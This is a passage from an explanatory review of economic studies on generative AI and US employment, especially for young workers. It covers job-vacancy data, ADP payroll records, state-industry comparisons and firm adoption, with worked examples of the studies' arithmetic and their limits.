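| Aged 55–64 | −1.7 → −1.2 | 0.7 → 0.1 | −2.8 → −0.9 | −2.1 → −2.6 |

Standard errors are between 0.2 and 0.5 for the three industries together, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for each one alone.

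Where there are more AI vacancies, these industries employ more graduates, men and people in mid-career, and fewer people in their early twenties. Palmedo and colleagues say they haven't shown that generative AI is the cause, and most of the pattern existed before 2023. They describe the relationship as more polarised since then, but the combined figures hardly support this. The gap between graduates and people who finished only high school narrowed, as did the gap between men and women. The youngest workers fell further behind those aged 25 to 34, but even their change of 0.9 jobs, the largest in the combined figures, would have a standard error of about 0.7 if the two estimates were independent.

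The results differ more between industries than between groups. In film and broadcasting, the figure fell for all eleven groups, while in publishing it rose for nine. A downturn in film that was worst in the big cities, where AI vacancies are also most common, could produce falls like these even if AI played no part in it.

The model also uses one fixed effect per metropolitan area for all groups of workers. If one city has always had both more AI vacancies and more graduates in publishing than another, the model will show a link between AI vacancies and graduate jobs even if nothing changes in either city. The AI vacancy count covers the whole information sector, so a telecoms company hiring machine-learning engineers raises the count used for film studios in the same city.

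### How far vacancies can be trusted

A vacancy records what an employer wants, and the employer may fill it, abandon it or use it to replace someone who has left. Vacancies for AI specialists do track hiring. After allowing for company size, Hampole and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between a company's AI vacancies and the number of people whose profiles show them starting AI jobs there. There is less reason to assume that vacancies track hiring for other jobs, whose numbers depend much more on how many people leave.

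Online advertisements also over-represent technical and professional work. The Maryland data come from companies' own websites, so they miss businesses that don't advertise there. Studies based on AI vacancies mostly cover large employers, because large firms are more likely to use AI in every industry that Hampole and colleagues examined, and more likely to have in-house projects that need specialists.

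Vacancies can miss firms that adopt AI without hiring specialists, which matters more now that a firm can buy AI subscriptions for its staff. Hampole and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey of firms that already used AI. Weighted by employment, about half had recently trained existing staff to use it, while only about 10% had hired people already trained in it. Hosseini and Lichtinger partly address this by looking for vacancies for "GenAI integrators", people who build generative AI into a firm's work, but this still misses firms that only buy ready-made tools.

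Generative AI has also made job advertisements easy to write, and those posted by employers who aren't serious about hiring, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn about, could hide a fall in demand for workers. Employers could also use a chatbot to write longer lists of requirements, so a rise in the number of skills listed per vacancy since 2022 need not mean that the jobs have changed.

In studying who is employed, vacancies are most useful for showing which occupations, skills and qualifications employers want more or less of. They don't record the age or sex of the people hired, and they miss promotions and departures, so researchers have to link them to résumés or employment records to see how a workforce has changed. Employment can also stay the same despite a real fall in vacancies. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since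 the arrival of large language models, job switching has fallen most among workers with high AI exposure and adoption. When fewer people leave for other jobs, employers have fewer posts to refill, so they advertise less even if they keep the same number of staff.

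## What do payroll records show by age?

Unlike vacancy data, payroll records show how many people a firm employs each month and how old they are. The best-known study using them is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised heavily in August 2026.

### The records

ADP runs payrolls for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count full-time employees under 70 at only those firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They also use a smaller set of firms with records going back to January 2018 to study more of the period before ChatGPT.

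The sample uses a fixed set of firms, so a company's switch to ADP isn't counted as hiring. But it leaves out firms that have opened or closed since 2021, and surviving firms may grow faster than the rest. Employment in the sample rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% rise in the official count of US payroll jobs. The sample also over-represents manufacturers, wholesalers and large firms, and includes hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees.

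The main advantage of payroll records is their size. The Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, covers 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month. The November 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues has data on 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 alone, enough to break that group down by occupation.

ADP sorts more than 7,000 job titles into standard occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank these occupations by GPT-4 exposure score and divide them into quintiles. In a similar sample, used in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the most exposed quintile held 38.3% of jobs in November 2022 and the least exposed held 6.4%. The largest occupations in the most exposed quintile include customer service representatives, accountants and human resources specialists. The least exposed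 quintile includes freight handlers, housekeepers and forklift drivers.

### From a growing total to a 19% gap

Employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, slightly less than in the whole sample. But employment fell by about 2% among people aged 22 to 25, while it grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among those aged 35 to 40.

Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so these figures compare two different sets of people.

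Among 22–25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed quintiles fell by about 11%, and employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Suppose each group started with 100 young workers. The exposed group ended with 89 and the less exposed group with 110. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would also have ended with 110, so it is 21 workers short, and 21 is 19% of 110:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

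The 19% in the study's headline and the 21-percentage-point difference between the two growth rates are two measures of the same gap.

The age group's total hardly moved because the two changes nearly cancelled out. The two most exposed quintiles held 57% of the group's jobs in November 2022 and the other three held 43%:

0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% = −6.3% + 4.3% = −2.0%

The fall is 1.9% when calculated from unrounded figures. People aged 22 to 25 held only about 7.4% of the sample's jobs, so the fall in their employment in exposed occupations reduces total employment by less than half a per cent.

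Older workers in the same occupations did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%, as fast as employment of young people in the less exposed quintiles. The fall among young workers was fairly widespread across occupations. Employment of 22–25-year-olds rose in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed quintile, but in only about 30% of those in the most exposed.

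The size of the fall depends partly on how Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat missing data. ADP has no job title for about 30% of workers, and in the latest revision they fill many of these gaps with the same worker's earlier or later title. With the gaps filled, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile was 12% below its November 2022 level by June 2026. It was 8% below when they left out workers with missing titles. As they point out, the pattern appears either way.

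### Software developers and customer service representatives

Software developers and customer service representatives are both in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, though their work, pay and training are very different. In the November 2025 version of the paper, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% between its late-2022 peak and September 2025, while employment of older developers continued to grow. Customer service representatives showed the same pattern by age.

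The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates a public dashboard of these trends every month. In October 2026, the lab reported large declines in employment for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest. In customer service, employment had fallen noticeably among workers up to age 30 and grown among older ones. The decline among developers may therefore have spread to people in their late twenties and early thirties, although the set of firms and the treatment of missing job titles have also changed since the earlier report.

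Less exposed occupations don't show this pattern. Employment trends for stock clerks differ little by age. Employment of home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, has grown fastest among the youngest workers. Marketing and sales managers, who are in the second most exposed quintile, show a pattern similar to developers, but employment has fallen less among their youngest workers.

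An ordinary slump in demand for software could also explain the contrast between young and older developers. If firms respond to a slump by no longer hiring, rather than by dismissing people, the number of young developers will fall first, because the older ones already have jobs. The results for customer service representatives are more helpful here, because a fall in demand for software is less likely to explain why firms employ fewer young people in that job.

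### Comparing occupations

To check the pattern across all occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues run a separate regression for each age group:

*g* = *a* + *b*₂*Q*₂ + *b*₃*Q*₃ + *b*₄*Q*₄ + *b*₅*Q*₅ + *e*

Here *g* is the percentage change in an occupation's employment between November 2022 and June 2026. *Q*₅ equals 1 if the occupation is in the most exposed quintile and 0 if it isn't, and the other *Q* terms work the same way. The least exposed quintile has no term, so *a* is its average change and *b*₅ is the difference between the average changes in the most and least exposed quintiles. The error term *e* covers everything else. The regression gives larger occupations more weight.

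The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The first two results columns use the firms with records since 2018, which are Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample for this purpose. The last column uses the firms with records since 2021.

| Age | Second most exposed quintile | Most exposed quintile | Most exposed quintile, firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 | −7.4 |
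| 31–34 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 35–40 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −3.2 |
| 41–49 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 50 and over | 1.5 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Standard errors range from 2.3 to 4.1 points, so the gaps for the youngest workers are far larger than chance would produce. In the most exposed quintile, no gap for workers aged 35 or older is statistically distinguishable from zero. A triple difference comparing the youngest workers with those aged 35 to 40 is −18.0 points (−17.9 − 0.1).

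The change with age is more gradual than the headline result suggests. Workers aged 26 to 30 in exposed occupations have also fallen behind, by roughly a third as much as the youngest, and their gap is statistically significant in the larger set of firms. The change with exposure is more abrupt. Among the youngest workers, the gaps for the second and third quintiles of exposure are 3.9 and −1.3 points, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The fall begins in the fourth quintile, which may be why Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the top two quintiles with the other three in their headline result.

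### Leaving out technology

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could have produced a gap like this even without AI. A 2022 change in US tax law may also have held back their hiring, because it stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they spent the money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the occupation regression without computer occupations, and then without firms in the information sector or computer systems design. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 19.3 points for the full set, 19.0 without the computer occupations and 16.6 without the technology firms.

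These results show that developers, the most discussed case, aren't driving the total. The results are much less informative about a shock to office work in general, because accountants, receptionists and human resources specialists remain in the comparison.

The pattern also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues include part-time and temporary staff, and when they let firms enter and leave the sample. With five other exposure scores in place of the GPT-4 ratings, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 10% to 13%.

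None of these checks covers very small firms, which rarely appear in the ADP sample. If young developers who would once have joined a large company now work for start-ups, the records would show a fall in employment that did not occur in the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have small and relatively senior workforces, which makes such a shift less likely, but they leave the question open.

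### Regions and states

The gap appears in all four regions of the United States. The table shows how employment of 22–25-year-olds changed in the most exposed quintile, and how much that change differed from the change in the least exposed quintile.

| Region | Change in most exposed quintile | Gap to least exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| West | −21% | −26 points |
| Northeast | −13% | −26 points |
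| Midwest | −9% | −14 points |
| South | −7% | −16 points |

The West and the Northeast have the same gap between exposed and least exposed jobs for young people, but for different reasons. In the West, exposed jobs fell steeply and the least exposed grew by about 5%. In the Northeast, exposed jobs fell much less, but the least exposed grew by about 13%.

The regional differences are uncertain. In the occupation regressions, the West's gap is 11.7 points larger than the Midwest's, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.8 points if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

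If AI is responsible, employment should have fallen most where people use AI most. The firms in the ADP records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which had adopted AI. They instead sorted states into four tiers by Claude use relative to the size of the labour force, using Anthropic's figures. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the tier with the most use, and fell least in the tier with the least use.

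This ranking is consistent with an effect of AI, but it is weak evidence for one. States where people use Claude heavily probably also have larger technology industries, so a slowdown in technology hiring could produce the same ranking. The 19% is also an absolute fall, so its match with the headline figure is a coincidence. A region's absolute fall can be a poor guide to its gap, as the Northeast shows.

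### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

So far the comparisons mix two things. Young people in exposed occupations may be losing ground to other young people at the same firm, or they may work for firms that are hiring fewer people of every kind. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a model that compares exposure quintiles within each firm:

log E[*y*(f, q, t)] = μ(f, q) + φ(f, t) + δ(q, t)

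Here *y* is the number of workers of a given age that firm f employs in quintile q in month t, and E[*y*] is the number the model predicts. The fixed effect μ accounts for the firm's usual number of workers in each quintile, and φ accounts for changes that affect all its quintiles in the same proportion in a given month. The remaining term, δ, is the change in employment in each quintile since November 2022, relative to the least exposed quintile. The model is a Poisson regression, a method for counts that can handle months in which a firm employs nobody in a quintile.

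Suppose a firm employs 50 young customer service representatives and 50 young warehouse workers. If it cuts the representatives to 45 and keeps all the warehouse workers, the ratio of representatives to warehouse workers falls from 1 to 0.9. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105, which economists call a fall of 10.5 log points. For small changes, log points are close to percentages.

The latest results for workers aged 22 to 25 are weaker than those in the first version. The table gives them in log points.

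| Data up to | Firms included | Second most exposed quintile | Most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | At least 10 young workers in every month | −10.5 | −11.7 |
| June 2026 | The same rule | −12.8 | −5.3 |
| June 2026 | Nearly all firms | −11.3 | −6.8 |

The estimate for the second most exposed quintile has held up well, but the estimate for the most exposed quintile has more than halved under the original rule. Chance alone would now produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The other five estimates in the table are statistically significant. Between the two versions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match ADP's occupations to exposure scores and began filling in missing job titles. They report that the within-firm estimates were more sensitive to these improvements than the simple comparisons.

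The most exposed quintile now shows a smaller within-firm fall than the quintile below it, which fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. The within-firm gaps are also much smaller than the headline gap of 19%, so some of that gap may come from differences between firms.

The smaller figures aren't necessarily the true effect of AI. The model removes a large class of rival explanations, but it can also remove part of AI's effect. If AI leads a firm to hire fewer young people in every occupation, φ absorbs that effect along with all the other causes. Firms that employ young people in only one exposure quintile also don't help estimate the gap between quintiles.

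### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The simple comparison of 0.89 with 1.10 gives a gap of 19% with data up to June 2026. The same measure gave 15% with data up to July 2025, so the gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months. The study's headline figures rose by six points, from 13% in August 2025 to 16% in November 2025 and 19% in August 2026, because the first two came from the within-firm model and the third from the simple comparison.

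The headline figures also measure the gap in different ways. The 16% corresponds to an estimate of 15 log points, which means that employment in the least exposed quintile ended up 16% ahead of the most exposed quintile (*e*^0.15 = 1.16) or, equivalently, that the most exposed quintile ended up 14% behind (*e*^−0.15 = 0.86). The 19% measures how far the exposed group is behind, so the comparable figure for November 2025 is 14%. The first version's estimate of 11.7 log points, shown in the table, puts the exposed group 11% behind.

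If Brynjolfsson and colleagues had kept their original model and rule for choosing firms, the headline figure for the most exposed quintile would have fallen to about 5% in 2026. They prefer the simple measure because it "requires no modeling choices". It avoids the choices that made the regression results unstable, but it still depends on the exposure score, where they divide the quintiles and how they treat missing job titles. It also has no controls, so it can show that the gap has widened but not why.

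In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". They accept that their less stable within-firm results raise legitimate questions about how much of the employment gap AI has caused and how far the gap extends beyond their sample. They also note that more and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they control for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys.

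They still think AI may have played a meaningful part, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates don't explain the fall in entry-level hiring well. They add that employment of young workers has fallen most where people mainly use AI for automation. The decline has come from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and base pay has changed little.

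### What the dashboard adds

The Stanford dashboard follows slightly different firms from the study, because each month it updates its sample to firms with records for the latest five years. At its launch, with data up to April 2026, it covered 25,000 firms that had employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Between those two dates, employment of 22–25-year-olds shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed quintile and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Compounded over the 41 months, these rates leave the most exposed quintile about 18% behind the least exposed, close to the study's figure. For workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed quintile and 2.0% in the least exposed.

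In its October 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the decline among young workers in exposed occupations has deepened. It also finds weaker signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

The update also compares women and men aged 22 to 25. The women are more exposed on average, with 43.8% working in the most exposed quintile, compared with 32.4% of the men. Since November 2022, employment in that quintile has shrunk by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% for young men. But young women have also done worse in the least exposed quintile, where their employment has grown by 1.3% a year and young men's by 2.7%. The gap between the two quintiles is therefore similar for both sexes, at 5.8 percentage points a year for women and 5.2 for men.

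Over the most recent year, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles was 4.2 percentage points for young men and 1.8 for young women. Young women's employment in the most exposed quintile fell faster than before, by 5.4%, but it also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed quintile, where AI is an unlikely cause.

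## Why do studies of industries within states find both gains and losses?

The ADP records cover few small firms, and the main sample leaves out any firm that opened after January 2021. Government records cover nearly all employers but contain little information about what each person does at work. Two studies of government records seem to contradict each other. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) found that industries more exposed to AI produced more, and that employment rose where AI requires people to work with it. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper from April 2026, found that the industries most exposed to AI employed fewer people aged 22 to 24.

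Both studies sort employment into state-industry cells, such as banking in Ohio. But they count different workers and compare different cells, so both can be right about employment. Their results on young people's pay are harder to reconcile.

### Comparing an industry with itself in other states

Johnston and Makridis use the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages for 2017 to 2024, which covers more than 95% of US employers. They scored each cell's exposure from the occupations it employed before the pandemic, and followed its output, employment and total pay year by year. Their model can be written as:

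ln *y*(i, s, t) = β(t) × *E*(i, s) + α(i, s) + γ(s, t) + δ(i, t) + ε

Here *y* is the employment, output or total pay of industry i in state s in year t, and *E* is the exposure of that industry-state cell. The fixed effect α removes lasting differences between cells. γ removes anything that affects a whole state in a given year, such as people moving to Texas, and δ removes anything that affects an industry across the country in a given year, such as a rise in the oil price. β(t) measures how much better or worse exposed cells were doing in year t than in the base year.

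In an article for the website ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston use the oil industry as an example because it employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers in Texas than in Oklahoma. The growth rates below are invented.

| Employment growth, 2020–2024 | Texas | Oklahoma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| Restaurants | 7% | 4% | 3 points |

Oil employment grew 6 points faster in Texas than in Oklahoma, but restaurant employment also grew 3 points faster, so half of the gap in oil probably comes from the general growth of Texas. In the model, the other 3 points count as the effect of exposure. If the oil industry is one standard deviation more exposed in Texas than in Oklahoma, and restaurants are equally exposed in both, β is about 3%.

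A boom confined to the oil industry in Texas can produce this result, though a national oil boom or a boom across the whole Texan economy can't. The industry may employ more programmers in Texas because more oil companies have their head offices there. Anything that helped head offices more than drilling sites after 2020 would then raise β, even if AI had no effect.

The size of the estimates also depends on the unit used to measure exposure. Exposure probably varies much less between states within the same industry than it does between industries, since banking, for example, is office work everywhere. Suppose the standard deviation is calculated across all combinations of state and industry, and an industry's exposure differs between two states by only a fifth of a standard deviation. A 0.8% employment gap between those states then becomes an effect of about 4% per standard deviation.

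### More output and jobs, but a smaller share for workers

According to the ProMarket article, by 2024 one standard deviation more exposure had raised a cell's output by about 10%, its employment by 3.9% and its total pay by 4.8%. The paper's abstract gives 7% for output, perhaps because that figure is an average over several years. The article's figures imply that output per worker rose by about 6% (1.10 / 1.039 = 1.059), while pay per worker rose by less than 1% (1.048 / 1.039 = 1.009).

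Workers therefore received a smaller share of what they produced. Makridis and Johnston put labour's share of output at roughly 60%, so suppose a cell produces $100 and pays its workers $60. After the rise it produces $110 and pays them $62.88:

62.88 / 110 = 57.2%

Labour's share has fallen by 2.8 percentage points. The article's figure of five points seems to be the gap between the two growth rates (10% − 4.8% = 5.2%). The article is right that workers get $2.88 of the extra $10, or about 29 cents of each additional dollar. It calls the remaining 71 cents profit, but some of that covers taxes on production and the wear of equipment.

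Johnston and Makridis then separate exposure to automation, where AI can do a task on its own, from complementary exposure, where it needs a person to work with it. Employment rose by about 4% with complementary exposure. With exposure to automation, employment didn't change significantly and total pay fell slightly. Their example of complementary exposure is radiology, where software flags anomalies in scans but doctors still make the diagnosis. US training places in radiology reached a record 1,451 in 2025.

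This split is based on the jobs a cell had before the pandemic. The Quarterly Census doesn't record occupations, so it can't show which jobs the cell added later. A cell with a lot of complementary work might have grown by hiring drivers or cleaners. An estimate that isn't statistically significant can still be large, so the result for automation doesn't rule out job losses.

To study individual pay, Johnston and Makridis turned to the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. Hourly wages began to rise with exposure in 2022, a year after output and employment. By 2023–24, one standard deviation more exposure went with hourly wages about 1.0% to 1.1% higher. The gains differed between groups:

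| Group | Wage gain | Compared with | Wage gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 1.4% | Non-graduates | 0.46% |
| Aged 22–30 | 1.4% | Aged 31–65 | 0.95% |
| Black workers | 1.4% | Other workers | 0.5% |
| Women | 1.1% | Men | 0.95% |

The estimates are substantially larger when the comparison isn't limited to people in the same occupation. Makridis and Johnston conclude that some workers moved into better-paid occupations. But average pay would also rise if employers stopped hiring for the worst-paid occupations.

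The employment gains came mainly from states where workers changed jobs often before the pandemic. In states with low turnover, exposure had practically no effect on employment and a smaller effect on wages. Makridis and Johnston take this as a sign that AI creates jobs when workers can move to growing firms and occupations. They recommend removing obstacles such as occupational licensing.

### Fewer young people in exposed industries

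Tucker uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which record workers' ages. According to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), employers report wages to state agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau links these reports to personal details held by the Social Security Administration. The data include a worker's industry but not their occupation, so Tucker, like Johnston and Makridis, has to measure the exposure of whole cells.

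After regression adjustments, employment of 22–24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of cells fell by 12% in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It was stable in less exposed industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Tucker's unadjusted figures follow the same pattern as their own ADP payroll data. The fall should be smaller than among exposed occupations in the ADP data, because even a highly exposed cell employs some young people whose work AI can hardly do.

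The fall came mainly from reduced hiring. The number of young people hired in the most exposed cells dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. The hiring rate, which is hires as a share of employment, had largely recovered by early 2025. Tucker explains that the rate recovered because the number of young employees had also fallen.

In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 young workers, a fifth leave or turn 25 each quarter and employers hire 200 new ones, so the number stays constant. Employers then cut hiring to 173 a quarter, while a fifth of the young workers still leave or turn 25 each quarter.

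| | Young workers | Hires per quarter | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| First quarter after the cut | 1,000 | 173 | 17.3% |
| After ten quarters | 880 | 173 | 19.7% |

In this example, employment falls by 12% without any extra dismissals. Someone who looked only at the hiring rate would think that hiring had recovered, although employers are still hiring 27 fewer young people every quarter. The example also shows that a fairly modest cut in hiring, of about 13%, is enough to produce a fall in employment of the size Tucker found, because young workers turn over so quickly.

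A few sectors make up most of the top fifth of industries by exposure, so a slump in one of them could have produced much of the 12%. But Tucker found that higher exposure went with fewer young workers and fewer hires across most sectors, which makes a slump in technology alone an unlikely explanation. The finding is weaker evidence against a change that affected office work in every sector, such as the spread of remote work.

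Tucker also uses a triple difference to compare young workers with older ones in the same industries, so a slump that hits all ages equally cancels out. Hiring of young workers fell abruptly relative to that of older workers when ChatGPT came out, both for new jobs and to replace people who had left. But the triple difference also gives some evidence that trends in young workers' employment, hiring and departures had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, so AI may have caused less than the full 12%.

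Tucker suggests two possible reasons for the earlier shift. One is remote work. The other is that workers in exposed occupations have become more educated, so more people may now start these jobs after the age of 24. Tucker also estimates that changes in interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the young workers' relative decline.

### How an industry can grow while its youngest group shrinks

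The two studies hardly conflict on the number of jobs, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab contrasts them in its review of the evidence. Johnston and Makridis count workers of all ages, and people aged 22 to 24 are a small part of any industry. Suppose a cell employs 1,000 people, of whom 60 are in that age group. The table applies both studies' estimates to this example.

| | Before | After | Change |
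|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24 | 60 | 53 | −12% |
| All others | 940 | 986 | +4.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,039 | +3.9% |

Losing seven young workers lowers the cell's total employment growth by only 0.7 percentage points. If the cell had lost half of its 60 young workers, its total employment would still have grown by 1.6%.

The studies also compare different cells. Johnston and Makridis compare each industry with itself in other states, whereas Tucker ranks all cells together, so the most exposed ones mostly belong to different industries from the least exposed ones. The two methods can give opposite answers from the same data, even for workers of the same age, as in this invented case:

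| Cell | Exposure | Employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, state A | 0.6 | −8% |
| Software, state B | 0.5 | −12% |
| Construction, state A | 0.1 | 2% |
| Construction, state B | 0.1 | 2% |

Software employment fell by 10% on average and construction employment rose by 2%, so a comparison between industries shows exposed cells falling 12 points behind. Within software, however, employment did 4 points better in the more exposed state. Because construction grew equally in both states, Johnston and Makridis's model would estimate a 4-point gain from greater exposure.

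The model finds a gain because the fixed effect δ removes the national fall in software jobs, whatever caused it. If ChatGPT led software firms in every state to hire fewer people, the model would leave out that loss. Tucker's comparison would include it, along with the effect of the end of the pandemic hiring boom in software. This is the same missing-intercept problem, but within each industry instead of across the whole economy.

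Actual figures for workers of all ages suggest that the choice of comparison matters. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compares industries with each other and finds that employment in computer systems design and other exposed sectors has trailed the rest of the economy. So the gain that Johnston and Makridis found may depend on comparing states within an industry, not only on counting older workers.

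The starting date may matter too. Johnston and Makridis find effects from 2021, while Tucker measures employment from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. As a hypothetical example, if employment in exposed cells, relative to other cells, rose from 100 in 2020 to 106 in late 2022 and then fell to 103 by 2024, a study starting in 2020 would find a gain of 3%, and one starting in late 2022 would find a loss of about 3%.

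Makridis and Johnston offer another explanation for why their results differ from the ADP findings. Large firms may cut jobs in occupations that AI can automate, while new firms open and workers move into jobs that AI complements. A count of the whole industry would include the new jobs, which a study of certain occupations at established firms would miss. This is a fair point about the ADP sample. If a software company replaces ten young programmers with twelve salespeople, employment in the industry rises even though employment in the exposed occupation falls.

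But new firms can't explain Tucker's result, because the Quarterly Workforce Indicators include them. If start-ups had hired all the young people turned away by established firms in their industry, the number of young workers there wouldn't have fallen. The young people turned away may still have found work in a less exposed industry, but Tucker's 12% figure doesn't show how many did.

A direct test would be to run Johnston and Makridis's model on Tucker's data, separately for each age group. If the results showed losses for young workers even in comparisons within an industry, age would explain much of the disagreement. If they showed gains, the disagreement would come mostly from whether studies compare states or industries.

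### Gains that began before ChatGPT

Johnston and Makridis interpret their results as effects of AI, so they have to explain why output and employment began to rise in 2021. They point to products that businesses could already buy, such as the marketing tool Jasper and Microsoft applications built on GPT-3, and to GitHub Copilot. Venture capital investment in AI start-ups also grew by 139% that year. But investment doesn't measure how many people used the products, and Copilot was available only as a limited preview in 2021.

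The effects are also very large relative to how much AI was in use. By 2024, output per worker was about 6% higher for each standard deviation of exposure. *Nine Raters, One Index* found that only a quarter of workers reported using AI software in the first half of that year. Suppose the share of users was 15 percentage points higher in a cell one standard deviation more exposed. If the whole gain came from these additional users, each would have had to produce about 40% more (0.15 × 40% = 6%). That is a large average gain across whole jobs, and far fewer people had such tools in 2021.

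The pandemic may explain some of the early gains. Office staff could work from home in 2020 and 2021, while many people in shops, factories and hospitals could not. Within an industry, states with more office staff also have higher AI exposure. The industry-year effect removes the pandemic's average effect on each industry, but not the difference in its effect between states with many office staff and states with few. Similar trends from 2017 to 2019 wouldn't rule this out, because the pandemic hadn't started yet.

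EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* raises the same doubt about the national figures. US productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. The acceleration began when AI investment was still small compared with the economy, and it coincided with an increase in job changes and new businesses as the pandemic eased, so AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause.

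A wave of new businesses after the pandemic could also explain the difference between states with high and low turnover. Johnston and Makridis argue that AI creates jobs where workers can easily move to new ones, but the new businesses would probably also have added the most jobs in those states. If many of these businesses did office work, they would have raised employment in exposed cells with or without AI.

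Data on where people actually use AI provide another test of the interpretation. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, combines Gallup surveys of workers with employment and output records. State-level industries in which more workers reported frequent AI use in 2025 and early 2026 had stronger output growth after 2020. Their employment also grew more, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference.

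The surveys measure AI use after the growth it is meant to explain, so these results don't show which came first. Growth may have led to AI use, since prosperous companies can more easily afford new software. The output result also disappears when Makridis and colleagues use a Census Bureau survey of employers, which measures AI use only by industry and so can't show differences between states in the same industry. They call their estimates descriptive, not causal.

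The evidence that output and employment grew faster in exposed cells is stronger than the evidence that AI caused the difference. Tucker's result has a similar weakness, since some of the shift among young workers may also have begun with the pandemic. But Tucker finds a sudden change when ChatGPT came out, which Johnston and Makridis don't report for their gains.

One of the two economists has since become less confident that young workers are doing well. That economist's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, *The Bottom Rung*, repeats the finding that output and employment rose together, but accepts that the young may be losing out. The economist had at first suspected that new firms were hiring the young people missing from the ADP records. Hosseini and Lichtinger then found a similar decline among junior staff, using résumé data and a different method.

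### Do young workers in exposed industries earn more?

The two studies disagree about pay even among young workers. Johnston and Makridis found that exposure raised hourly wages more for people aged 22 to 30 than for older workers. Tucker found that earnings of people aged 22 to 24 grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in less exposed ones.

Part of the difference may come from the ages studied. Tucker's age group covers only a third of the years between 22 and 30, and people in their late twenties often have several years of experience. They could be gaining from AI while new graduates lose. The studies also measure different things. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators record earnings but not hours, so young people's earnings could grow slowly because they worked fewer hours, even if their hourly wages rose.

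Changes in who gets hired could also raise average wages. Suppose an industry employs ten young people, six at $30 an hour and four at $20, for an average of $26. If it stops filling two of the $20 jobs, the average rises to $27.50, although nobody has had a pay rise. Average wages among employed young people can therefore rise while demand for young workers falls. But the same effect should have raised average earnings in Tucker's data, so it can't explain why they grew more slowly there.

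The studies conflict less than one second-hand summary suggests. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) describes an earlier version of Johnston and Makridis's study as finding gains in both wages and employment, particularly among young and highly educated workers. But the Quarterly Census doesn't record age, and the ProMarket article breaks down only wages by age. Tucker's data, which are much better suited to counting young people's jobs, show a fall in those jobs.

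## What happens to junior and senior staff in firms that adopt generative AI?

Exposure scores don't show which employers use AI, so several economists have compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that had not. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at US adopters fell about 9% behind other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Studies of chatbot use in Denmark and of AI spending by US firms found no such fall among adopters.

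### Why AI could reduce junior jobs

In experiments, AI usually helps beginners most. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, and by more among beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger use a model to explain why a firm could still need fewer beginners even if AI makes them more productive.

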